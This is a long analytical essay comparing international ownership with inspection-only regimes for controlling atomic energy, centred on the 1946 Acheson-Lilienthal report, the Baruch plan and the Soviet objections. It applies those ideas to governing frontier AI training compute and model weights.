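# International ownership versus inspection as ways to control atomic energy and frontier AI

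## Kinds of control, and the two technologies they are meant for

International control of a dangerous technology means that a body acting for many states decides, or at least checks, who may use it and for what. Two designs for such a body recur. Under inspection alone, nations or companies carry out the dangerous activity, and the outside body only checks that they follow the rules. Under international ownership, the body owns the dangerous facilities or materials and may also run them. Governments first faced this choice in 1946, over atomic energy. They face it again with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and some writers now propose an internationally owned AI project.

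*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, makes the classic case for international ownership. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own and run the dangerous stages of atomic energy, on the grounds that inspecting national programmes could not give security. The report began with a committee that the US Secretary of State, James F. Byrnes, set up on 7 January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what safeguards the United States should ask for in coming talks at the United Nations. The other members were Vannevar Bush, James B. Conant, John J. McCloy and Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, their head, who chaired the Tennessee Valley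 Authority (a federal power and development agency); J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory; and three company executives, Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They toured the plants, argued for about seven weeks, and dated their text 16 March 1946. Byrnes published it as a basis for discussion, not as a statement of policy.

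The talks took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version of the plan there on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet Union replied five days later with its own proposals. The two governments never agreed. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the negotiators gave up in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic explosion. The negotiators left a careful vocabulary for kinds of control that is still useful.

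### How uranium becomes bomb material

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons and can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb needs either uranium with a far higher share of uranium-235, typically around 90 per cent, or plutonium-239, which hardly exists in nature.

The uranium route starts at a mine. A mill concentrates the ore, a refinery purifies it, and a chemical plant turns it into a gas. An enrichment plant (called an isotope separation plant in the documents of the 1940s) then raises the share of uranium-235. Enrichment is slow because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The plant has to exploit a weight difference of about one per cent, so it passes the gas through many stages, each of which raises the share only slightly.

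Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and reaching that level takes most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none of those are lost, a plant must remove about 825 of the heavier atoms to reach 4 per cent, and only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. By the standard formula for separation effort, a plant that leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste has done about two-thirds of the work needed for bomb-grade uranium when its product reaches 4 per cent.

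The plutonium route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239 within days. This happens in every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, whatever the operator wants, and a large modern power reactor makes about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. Fuel that stays in for a long time also builds up other plutonium isotopes, which make a weapon harder, though not impossible, to design. A chemical separation plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium, which ordinary chemistry can do because plutonium and uranium are different elements.

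Thorium is the source of a third material, uranium-233. It cannot start a chain reaction by itself, so it has to be placed in a reactor that also contains uranium or another nuclear fuel. In 1946 it was still an official secret that thorium then turns into something fissionable, and Wu points out that Barnard and colleagues therefore could not tell their readers why they wanted to keep thorium out of certain reactors. The treaty that founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community, later grouped plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium together as "special fissile material".

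A country that wants electricity therefore builds most of what a country that wants bombs would build. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) called the productive processes for peaceful and destructive uses "identical and inseparable" until very late in manufacture. An inspector cannot tell an enrichment plant's purpose from its machinery. The two uses differ in how far the operator takes the enrichment, how long the fuel stays in the reactor, and where the product goes.

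The delegates of 1946 were reassured by the scale of atomic production. The Commission estimated that a thief would need many tons of ore to get a few pounds of nuclear fuel. Its report also gave the dimensions of the American plants, including the plutonium works at Hanford, which covered 600 square miles and had taken 780,000 cubic yards of concrete. Scale is much less reassuring for enrichment today, because a modern centrifuge plant can fit into an ordinary industrial building and draws comparatively little power.

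### How chips become an AI model

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The developer starts with random weights. The program predicts the next fragment of a text (a token, roughly a short word), measures its error, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In further training, the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights according to how well it did.

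The whole computation is a training run, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. (FLOP per second is a measure of chip speed.) A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A specialised AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice would need about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips, wired together so that they can share results quickly, would need about seventeen days. Developers therefore train models in data centres, which are large halls of chips with their own cooling and power supply. The biggest training runs are much larger than this example.

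Running a finished model takes much less computation, about two operations per weight per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second of one chip's time. The training run used as many operations as thirty billion such answers. So training is a large, concentrated event, while the work of running a model can be done in small pieces almost anywhere.

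An observer who saw only how busy the chips were might struggle to tell whether a model was being trained or used, because the same chips do both and a model also runs when it attempts tasks during training. The weights are also easy to carry, since 100 billion of them at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies them can use the model on a single well-equipped server without a training run. Copying leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not detect it.

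### Three dangers

The first danger is a race between states, in which each government pushes ahead with the technology because it fears that another will develop it first. The second is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses the technology to do harm, as when a government bombs a city or a criminal group uses a model to break into computer networks. The third is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, which can happen whoever owns the system.

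An arms race and misuse were both dangers in 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of atomic policy from 1944 to 1951, describes the problem of those years as avoiding destructive uses and an arms race while still sharing the benefits widely. Misalignment did not exist, because reactors could fail but had no aims. Wu remarks that the United Nations paid little attention to safety in the 1940s. Every control that the delegates discussed applied to the conduct of people and governments.

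### The ladder of controls

The Commission used "control" to mean any type of safeguard, and defined five types. With ownership added, they form a rough scale. The right-hand column below illustrates how the same ideas could apply to AI.

| Control | A reactor | A data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | The operator measures and reports all fuel that enters and leaves. | The operator reports its chips and the computation each training run used. |
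| Inspection | Independent inspectors test the scales and watch the gates. | Independent inspectors count the chips and compare the logs with the declared runs. |
| Supervision | Resident officials can order a shutdown to take a full inventory. | Resident officials can halt a training run until they have examined it. |
| Management | The international body appoints the director, who sets the operating schedule. | The international body appoints the director, who decides which runs go ahead. |
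| Licensing | The operator may run the reactor only with approved fuel and below a stated power. | The company may train models only below a stated number of FLOP. |
| Ownership | The international body holds title to the reactor and its fuel. | The international body holds title to the chips and the weights. |

The weaker kinds of control overlap. Accounting starts as paperwork, and an auditor can check whether the figures are consistent without leaving the office. The UN Atomic Energy Commission thought this too weak by itself. It wanted independent people to observe the measurements, check the instruments and perhaps weigh everything again, which makes accounting part of inspection. Inspection may also require the plant to work in a prescribed way so that inspectors can follow what happens, and the Commission regarded this as close to supervision. Supervisors work alongside the management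 every day and can demand that engineers design a plant to make theft difficult. The more they intervene, the closer they come to managing the plant, which means having direct power over daily decisions.

A licence is permission to do something on conditions set by the licensing body. Those conditions can include accounting, inspection or supervision, and they determine how strict the licence is, so licensing doesn't really have a fixed place in a ranking of controls by strictness. A demanding licence could bind an operator more tightly than a light inspection regime would.

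Ownership is also less simple than the table suggests. The Commission noted that an owner normally has the right to manage but that management "need not imply ownership", so an international body could run a plant that belongs to somebody else. The body could also own a plant and lease it to a national operator, which the Commission thought could achieve much the same as a licence. One can therefore learn little from the word "ownership" without also knowing who operates the plant. The American consultants of 1946 wanted an international body to both own and operate plants. In the passage on production plants in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, operations like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge would be "owned and conducted by the Authority".

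In its first report, in December 1946, the Commission said that control did not require an international body to own mines or ore in the ground, and it left open who should own nuclear fuel in transit. By its second report, in September 1947, the majority had concluded that nations and individuals could not safely hold property rights in nuclear fuel or dangerous facilities. The majority meant the international body to hold title as a "trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly", a phrase Wu quotes. The treaty would closely limit what the body could do with its property, and would not let it decide for itself how to spread plants and stockpiles among countries.

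An international monopoly is a rule that only the international body may carry out a given activity, so anyone else who does it breaks the law. International ownership can exist without a monopoly, as when an international body owns an enrichment plant while a dozen governments and companies run plants of their own.

How well any of these controls works depends on how a government would try to get round it, and the Commission's programme of work named three ways. In diversion, an operator takes material from a declared, permitted plant for a forbidden use, which is what accounting and inspection are aimed at. A clandestine facility never appears in the accounts, so the international body has to search for it, for example with aerial surveys. In seizure, the host state takes over an international plant or stockpile on its territory, which needs no concealment. The Commission's 1946 findings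 covered diversion and clandestine plants but left seizure for later.

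## The 1946 argument that inspection alone would fail

Barnard and colleagues began with the arrangement that most people proposed after Hiroshima, a treaty that banned atomic bombs and relied on inspection alone to enforce the ban. They tried to make it work, but after several weeks all five consultants agreed that it offered no prospect of security. They gave technical reasons, but thought the political, social and organisational ones mattered more.

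### The technical premises

The argument starts from the overlap between peaceful and military atomic work, which means that a treaty banning only bombs would leave each government relying on the others' word. The consultants thought this put too much pressure on national good faith, because a state could build bombs in secret and use them without warning. Inspectors would therefore have to verify that governments were keeping their word.

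A technical committee that reported to the War Department had already studied the problem of control. Its chairman was the engineer Manson Benedict, and its members included the physicists Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher and Philip Morrison. After consulting it, Barnard and colleagues concluded that every step on every route from ore to weapon needed some control, and that outside control at any single step would not be reliable enough. Inspectors who watched only the enrichment plants would miss a state that was extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. If they also watched the declared reactors, they would still need to know how much uranium had left the mines, because some of it could be fuelling a hidden reactor.

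Inspectors would also need to understand a plant as well as the people who ran it, and the consultants doubted that a body which only inspected could do this for long. Atomic science was changing quickly, an inspector cannot look for a process he has never heard of, and an operator who meant to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible. The consultants gave the example of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were huge and used enormous amounts of power. They thought this would quite probably always be true of enrichment, but pointed out that no law of nature required it. Their caution was justified, because modern centrifuge plants are so much smaller that inspectors looking for something the size of Oak Ridge would miss them.

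### The human premises

The consultants thought the human difficulties mattered even more. An inspectorate needs scientists and engineers who could easily find more interesting work, but it can offer them only auditing, policing and looking for bad faith. The consultants expected the best people to turn this down. They thought the job might instead attract the kind of man who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. The airlines, by contrast, had recruited able young people because they were a growing industry with a future.

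The inspectorate would also have to be large. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant (an enrichment plant that forces uranium gas through porous barriers) would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of preventing diversion. They didn't show how the figure was calculated, so it is hard to know how much it depended on the design of diffusion plants. But the duties they listed would require many people. Inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and track where scientists, technologists and probably even students were working.

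All these inspectors would be foreigners with special legal privileges, and they would inevitably see some industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else would. They also thought the prying would damage the inspectors' own morale and loyalty.

Inspection also keeps calling a nation's good faith into question. The consultants thought foreign ministries and general staffs might learn to tolerate this among themselves. But they expected trouble, in domestic politics as well as abroad, when foreign officials went round factories asking ordinary citizens questions that implied their country was lying. Sooner or later a government would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it, and the consultants did not believe anyone could prevent such incidents.

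### Why governments would cheat

An overstretched and unpopular inspectorate matters only if someone wants to cheat. The consultants argued that suspicion would give a government reason to build a bomb secretly, even if it had just agreed to give the bomb up.

Suppose that two rival states both run reactors for electricity, as the treaty allows. Each knows that the other is producing plutonium, but not what the other will do with it. The cautious course for each is to make some secret preparations, but any hint of them confirms the other side's fears. Even a government that meant to keep the treaty would want to build up its industry and hold something in reserve. Competition for uranium would make things worse because the rich deposits were in a few places, and the consultants expected this rivalry to be far stronger than the existing one over oil. They called national rivalry "the heart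 of the difficulty" and thought it would defeat any system of policing.

### Which premises depend on rivalry

The table below separates the difficulties any inspectorate would face from those that arise only among rivals, a distinction Barnard and colleagues did not make. It also shows whether each difficulty would remain if an international body ran the plants.

| Difficulty | Does it depend on rivalry? | Would it remain if an international body ran the plants? |
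|---|---|---|
| Peaceful and military work share most steps. | No. | Yes, but the body would decide how each plant runs. |
| Every stage needs control. | Partly. Light checks might do if nobody had a motive to cheat. | Yes, though managers would do much of the checking. |
| Inspectors fall behind new science. | Partly. Operators with nothing to hide could teach them. | Much less, because the body's own staff would do the work. |
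| Policing attracts poor recruits. | No. | Less, because the body could also offer research and engineering jobs. |
| Foreign staff cause friction. | Partly. Trust would make them more welcome. | Yes. The body would bring in foreign managers too. |
| Inspection challenges national good faith. | Mostly. | Less at the plants, but just as much in searches for hidden ones. |
| Suspicion leads governments to cheat. | Yes. | Possibly. It depends on how far governments trust the body. |

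Recruitment and out-of-date knowledge are problems for inspection, but neither is enough to show that international ownership is needed. An inspectorate could run its own laboratories, which would give its staff better work and keep them in touch with the science. Barnard and colleagues thought this insufficient, because they believed that a body had to design and operate reactors, and prospect for ore, before its staff would notice new dangers. That is plausible, since people do learn a technology by working with it, but Barnard and colleagues offered no evidence of how much more staff would learn this way than they would in laboratories. Their pessimism about recruits also looks overdone, since Wu in 1972 described the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as professionals in a complicated art.

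The objection that inspection causes friction is awkward for anyone who favours ownership, because ownership could cause friction too. A body that operates a plant needs managers and engineers there, and if it recruits them internationally, it could easily bring in more foreigners than an inspectorate would. The consultants partly conceded this, writing that a complete international monopoly over atomic energy would repeat, to a lesser degree, the irritation and suspicion they had found in inspection. They hoped that people who came to build something useful would be more welcome than people who came to look for violations.

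Most of the argument therefore depends on rivalry, as the consultants more or less said. They thought inspection was unworkable as the sole means of control because it could not police the competition between nations. The argument gives much less reason to reject inspection among states on good terms.

The argument also assumes that international ownership would remove the rivalry. Ownership could certainly end lawful competition for uranium and reactors, but it is much less clear that it could end a general rivalry like that between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each government might still fear that the other had a secret facility. On this point, the consultants relied on any national plant being illegal in itself and so a clear warning to everyone else.

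### The inspection that would remain

The consultants still called inspection a vital component of any system, but they wanted other measures to reduce the inspectors' task until it was practical. The version of their text published by Atomic Archive lists six criteria for a workable plan. Three bear directly on inspection: the plan should reduce enforcement to a manageable size, include constructive work as well as policing, and minimise rivalry in the dangerous parts of the field.

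Barnard and colleagues foresaw large-scale, systematic inspection only for raw materials. Geologists from the Atomic Development Authority would survey the world for uranium and thorium, and in doing so would notice anyone mining illegally. They would have the right to return to any region when new knowledge gave them reason to.

Engineers from the Authority would inspect nationally run power reactors during frequent visits made mainly to advise the operators. The operator's licence and fuel lease would give them the right to enter. In its own plants, the Authority could choose layouts and processes that made theft easy to detect. It could also leave an ore deposit unmined if the output would be too hard to audit.

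The Authority would have no right of access to some suspicious sites. The consultants suggested that it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in. They admitted that this idea raised many unanswered questions. An obvious one is what would happen if the government refused. An inspectorate without plants of its own would face the same problem.

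### Could a government hide a bomb programme?

Part of the consultants' case for ownership also supports inspection. They argued that the Authority would catch violators because a secret programme running from mine to bomb, if large enough to be a threat, would be so vast and involve so many difficult tasks that it "should be impossible to hide". If so, inspectors could find it whether or not an international body owned the legal plants. Earlier in the report, however, the consultants had allowed that a government might conceal even a vast effort.

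The 1946 argument can be partly defended. Under inspection alone, a government would not have to hide its whole atomic programme, because most of it would be legal. It could mine uranium and run reactors openly, divert some of the plutonium, and hide only the final steps. The size of an atomic programme therefore helps inspectors find one that is entirely secret, but it helps them much less in detecting diversion.

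The point about size also assumes that a violator must start at the mine. Wu observed that the consultants seemed to have given little thought to a black market in fissionable material. A buyer there could skip the largest and most visible stages of production, which would be as much of a problem for an international owner as for an inspectorate.

### Denatured fuel

The consultants proposed licensing nations and companies to run research reactors, produce radioactive tracers and generate about half of atomic power. They feared that a total monopoly by the Authority would be hard to live under and might lose public support.

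The consultants' plan needed a fuel that would run a reactor but not make a bomb. They believed that the Authority could "denature" both uranium-235 and plutonium by adding something that spoiled the material as an explosive but left it useful as fuel. A government could remove the additive, but only with complex installations and considerable skill. The consultants thought that a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. They warned that new discoveries could change this and that the Authority would have to keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous work.

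On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. Wu found that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice 25 years later.

Ordinary uranium fuel comes closest to what the consultants wanted, because nobody can make a bomb from it directly. But anyone with an enrichment plant can remove the uranium-238, and the supplier has already done most of the enrichment. Plutonium from long-used fuel is also harder to make into a bomb, but not impossible.

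This failure weakens the consultants' plan more than it weakens their criticism of inspection. Without denatured fuel, nations could not safely run any large class of power reactors under light supervision. The Authority would have had to take over nearly all atomic power, which the consultants thought people would resent, or inspect national reactors closely, which they had hoped to avoid.

### The American retreat from owning mines

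According to Wu's study, which draws on earlier histories, disagreement about inspection began as soon as the consultants presented their plan to Acheson's committee. Conant and Groves both thought the consultants had played down the need for inspection too much and described it too negatively. Conant considered it vital that inspectors be able to go where they needed to. McCloy wondered whether the plan might be a way to change Russia's closed society, but Acheson did not think an agreement on atomic energy could settle the basic political quarrel. Lilienthal readily made changes to meet Conant's and Groves's objections, but Wu judges that the report's general tone on inspection stayed negative.

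Baruch's own team objected to ownership. Searls, a mining engineer, did not believe that an international body could manage all the sources of uranium and thorium. Mining company representatives made similar arguments, and one executive warned Baruch that international administration would upset wages and be tremendously difficult to manage. Hancock, another member of the team, thought that ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He also pointed out that some countries' economies depended on mines that produced uranium as a by-product, and he did not think those countries would hand the mines over. He preferred more inspection. Acheson told him that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men left the matter unresolved.

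Baruch then proposed in his speech that the Authority bring the world's uranium and thorium under its "dominion", a usefully vague word. He said the exact form of control would depend on the geology, mining, refining and economics of each kind of deposit. A later American memorandum specified that the Authority would have "complete and absolute ownership" of uranium and thorium once produced, but that nations and companies could go on running the mines under its controls.

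Baruch gave up less at the stages after mining. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous activities, so the Authority would not have to own every plant. But he insisted that it manage any plant where uranium or thorium reached the point of dangerous use, and that it own the fissionable material produced there. The Americans had therefore retreated from international ownership of mines, and to some extent of plants, without returning to inspection alone.

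Searls had the stronger argument about mines. Barnard and colleagues had relied on expert opinion that rich uranium deposits occurred only under very special geological conditions, which would limit the areas the Authority had to survey and control. Wu reports that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. According to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, uranium ore had proved so much more abundant than expected by the 1950s that controlling the mines was no longer workable. This was a serious problem for both American plans, because Baruch too had called tight control of raw materials the keystone.

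Summerscales also credits Baruch with adding mandatory inspection to the plan. That is a little misleading, because the consultants had already included inspectors. Baruch made the demand for access more explicit and added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

### The Soviet objection

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted the opposite order. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, he proposed on 19 June 1946 that states first agree to prohibit the possession, production and use of atomic weapons. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force. This was close to the bare promise that the consultants had thought worthless.

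In July Gromyko told the Commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American plan "in any way" in its present form, according to Time. He based his case on sovereignty. According to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, he called it a cornerstone of the United Nations and said that an autonomous control agency was irreconcilable with the UN Charter. Later, in a comment quoted by Wu, he called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because they would let the agency interfere in the internal life of states.

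He was equally hostile to the inspection that Baruch proposed. Wu quotes him as saying that it could not be reconciled with sovereignty. *Atomic Energy Control*, an N.Z. Press Association dispatch of 31 July, reports him as saying that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. Baruch replied in October that every treaty takes away some sovereignty, and that states sign treaties freely because they gain from them.

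Gromyko's reaction supports the consultants' prediction that governments would resent foreign inspectors, but not their remedy of international ownership, because he objected to international managers just as strongly. Ownership would also still have involved inspectors. Under the plan in the Commission's first report, in December 1946, an international body would have run the dangerous plants, and inspectors would have had unimpeded access to the territory of every participating country.

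The Soviet position on inspection softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that on 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose verification altogether. It also reports that in November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed.

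The Soviet offer remained narrow. Wu reports that Soviet negotiators would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but not inspectors permanently stationed in a country. The American government thought the proposals were mostly about bookkeeping, and the majority of the Commission complained that the proposals virtually ignored clandestine facilities. Still, by the end of the negotiations the Soviet Union had accepted some inspection in principle but no international ownership. Hancock seems to have judged the negotiations better than Acheson on this point.

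These offers may not have meant much. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko's conclusion, some forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and did not expect Truman to give up American weapons either. If Gromyko was right, the talks would probably have failed whichever design the Americans had chosen, so their failure is poor evidence about whether inspection or ownership would have worked better.

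## A forbidden act as a warning signal

Barnard and colleagues also argued that their plan would make violations much easier to recognise. If nations may mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine or reactor learns very little, because he still has to work out what the owner intends to do with the product. If only the Atomic Development Authority may do these things, a mine or reactor run by anyone else is a violation, whatever its purpose. A rule like this, which can be broken by an observable act alone, is called a bright line.

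### The mine and the reactor

The consultants gave two examples, both in the text published by Atomic Archive. The first is a uranium mine. Under inspection alone, a government could legally open one, and inspectors would have to check that the ore went only to peaceful uses. Under the Authority's monopoly, mining or possessing the ore would itself be illegal. The consultants called opening such a mine a "red light", and thought other countries need not wait for evidence that anyone would misuse the ore. Wu adds that this warning would come early, because mining is the first step towards a bomb.

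The second example is a reactor that makes plutonium. A government that built one would break the rule even if it wanted the reactor for electricity. The consultants called this a "plain and simple danger signal". They also wanted to outlaw "any move in that direction", which is much less clear, because it would cover pouring a reactor's foundations and arguably also training reactor engineers.

Baruch kept this argument when he revised the plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he reasoned that verification would be fairly simple because a national authority would clearly be in violation by merely possessing a plant to convert or enrich uranium.

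The argument still has supporters. Acton (2009), in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, objected to the weight the IAEA places on a state's intentions, which its inspectors do not and cannot assess. He thought this led to arguments about ambiguous activities that nobody could settle, and so made decisive action less likely. In a blog post the same month, *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), he traced the idea to the consultants' remark that it is "not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

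### What a find would prove

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference the rule could make. Suppose 20 of 1,000 states (2 per cent) are seeking a bomb. If national reactors are legal, 95 per cent of the bomb-seekers and 60 per cent of the other states run one openly. If national reactors are illegal, the bomb-seekers hide theirs, and inspectors find a reactor in only 50 per cent of those states. The other states obey the rule, but inspectors wrongly report a reactor in 0.5 per cent of them.

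| | National reactors are legal | National reactors are illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-seekers with a reported reactor | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other states with a reported reactor | 588 of 980 | About 5 of 980 |
| Chance that a state with a reported reactor seeks a bomb | About 3 per cent | About 67 per cent |

When reactors are legal, seeing one raises the estimated chance that a state is seeking a bomb only from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. When they are illegal, a report of one raises it to about 67 per cent, even though inspectors now miss half of the bomb-seekers, because nearly all innocent states no longer have reactors. If 5 per cent of innocent states had one anyway, perhaps because they were short of electricity, there would be 49 such states, and a report would raise the estimate to only about 17 per cent.

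These percentages concern whether a state wants a bomb. Whether it has broken the rule is a separate question, which inspectors could settle by confirming that the reactor exists. The consultants treated the two questions as one when they called a violation an unambiguous sign of "warlike purposes". But a government might break the rule for prestige or electricity. Other states could still be entitled to act against it, because the treaty would not require them to prove a motive.

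The rule does not help inspectors find a hidden reactor. In the example, ten states seeking a bomb escape notice, and a state where inspectors have found nothing still has about a 1 per cent chance of being one of them. That is half the original 2 per cent, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a state is not seeking a bomb.

In a passage on the Authority's functions published by Atomic Archive, the consultants wrote that finding an operation that ought not to exist is much easier than telling whether someone is misusing a lawful one. An illegal operation is easier to recognise, but they seem to have overlooked that it may well be harder to discover, because the owner of an illegal reactor, unlike the owner of a legal one, has a reason to hide it. The consultants relied on a whole bomb programme being too large to hide.

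### When the signal works

The treaty has to define the forbidden act in terms that inspectors can observe. In the chapter "'Safe' and 'Dangerous' Activities" (Atomic Archive), the consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of three problems: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or making these into a weapon. They exempted quantities small compared with what a bomb needs. This definition works well for an enrichment plant but badly for research on atomic explosives, which the consultants also wanted to keep out of national hands, because much of that work could be done with little visible equipment.

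The warning signal is also less clear at the power reactors the Authority would license. These were supposed to run on denatured fuel and contain no other uranium or thorium, so that they would use up nuclear fuel without making any more. The consultants suggested building the internal structure from iron or lead that nobody could remove. An operator who managed to replace some of it with uranium would have a reactor that made plutonium. The legal and illegal versions might look the same from outside, so someone would have to check what was inside.

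The forbidden act also needs to be hard to confuse with innocent ones. Mining is a poor example because uranium ore can contain other useful metals, such as vanadium, and a company that wanted only the vanadium would still dig up uranium. The Authority planned to sell such by-products itself, but this would reduce the problem only if mining countries handed over their mines, and Hancock doubted they would.

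The monopoly also has to be nearly complete. If a dozen governments may legally run enrichment plants, another national plant is no warning, even if an international body owns one too. This would have been a problem during the transition to international control, when some national plants would still have been legal and inspectors would have had to know which. In the section on that transition published by Atomic Archive, the consultants promised a great measure of security against surprise attack only when the plan was "fully in operation".

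Finally, other states have to respond to the warning. The consultants' criteria, as Atomic Archive gives them, required a warning early enough for other nations to act, alone or together, but did not show that those nations would act. In the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

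Iklé developed the point in a 1961 article, which *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) examines. He distinguished military measures that only restore the balance from before the treaty from measures that punish the violator. If other states only restore the balance, a government that cheats gains when it escapes notice and loses little when it is caught. Iklé therefore thought the other states had to be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. He expected little from world opinion because he thought people would soon forget the violation.

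Baruch proposed fixing penalties in advance. His list of violations, which Evatt passed on to colleagues in the Australian government in *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, included possessing a bomb or bomb material illegally and running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch said that punishment was central to the security system, and he wanted no permanent member of the Security Council to be able to veto it. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, thought the veto was irrelevant. As *International Control of Powerful Technology* recounts, he argued that once a country had broken the treaty, the others would be free to take any action they thought necessary, including war.

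Wallace may have been right about what other governments would be free to do after a violation, but they might not want to do it. Roberts observed that parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the Middle East had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states little interest in restoring Iraq's. He also found that American allies often doubted Washington's evidence of violations, so governments can dispute whether a forbidden act happened even when a clear rule settles what it would mean.

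Even the undisputed discovery of a violation may not be enough. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes how North Korea was caught doing undeclared plutonium work, first announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, and completed its exit in January 2003.

### Whether the signal requires ownership

An international monopoly provides a warning signal because it makes national plants illegal, but a treaty can forbid those plants without giving an international body any of its own. If a treaty banned all enrichment and plutonium production, any enrichment plant would be a violation. This signal would be at least as clear as the one the consultants wanted, because inspectors would never have to distinguish a forbidden plant from a permitted one. There would also be no lawful plants from which anyone could divert material.

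A licensing rule also creates a bright line, as Baruch's list of violations shows. If every legal plant has a licence, a plant without one is illegal whatever its purpose. But licensed plants stay in national hands. Inspectors still have to make sure that the operators are not diverting material, and licensing does not make diversion any easier to recognise. An international operator would have less reason to divert material for one government, although its staff could still be bribed or threatened.

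According to *International Control of Powerful Technology*, people working on atomic policy in the 1940s concluded that they could not simply ban the technology, because the world would lose its benefits. The consultants also pointed out that the safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, since the fuel for research reactors and licensed power reactors had to come from large production plants. They estimated that every kilowatt generated in a safe reactor would require about another kilowatt from a dangerous one. A ban on the dangerous plants would therefore eventually have deprived the safe reactors of fuel.

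Breaking a ban is also a less reliable warning signal when the ban denies countries something they need. A country that needs electricity and has no lawful way to get atomic power has an innocent reason to break the rule. If enough countries do so, the situation starts to resemble the version of the example in which 5 per cent of innocent states had a reactor. An international body that runs the dangerous plants can supply fuel and power, so a government that builds its own has a much weaker excuse. This seems to me the best reason for adding international operation to a ban.

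A country loses its excuse for building its own plant only if it can get materials reliably and at an acceptable price. The consultants left open how the Authority would share out its materials and what it would charge. A country that the Authority refused, or that doubted future deliveries, could again claim an innocent reason to build its own plant. A treaty could also meet demand by licensing a few national plants and requiring them to sell to everyone. Buyers would then depend on a foreign government, and inspectors would have to watch for diversion by that government.

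By running plants itself, the Authority would also gain knowledge that might help it find hidden ones. For example, the consultants expected it to learn which customers used a great deal of electricity, which was a clue because enrichment plants needed so much. This clue is much less useful now that centrifuges draw comparatively little power. The consultants also wanted the Authority to study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know when the boundary between safe and dangerous work had to move. An inspectorate with its own laboratories could do some of this too.

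### Which technologies suit a bright line

Political scientists have compared 24 military technologies to explain why states managed to limit some and not others. They looked at two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how developers build it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

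When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to see more. When the technology is highly integrated into military and civilian activities, inspectors also learn more about other things, including military and commercial secrets. The comparison covers 29 cases in four groups, with some technologies counted more than once because they changed over time.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Cases | Usual result |
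|---|---|---|---|
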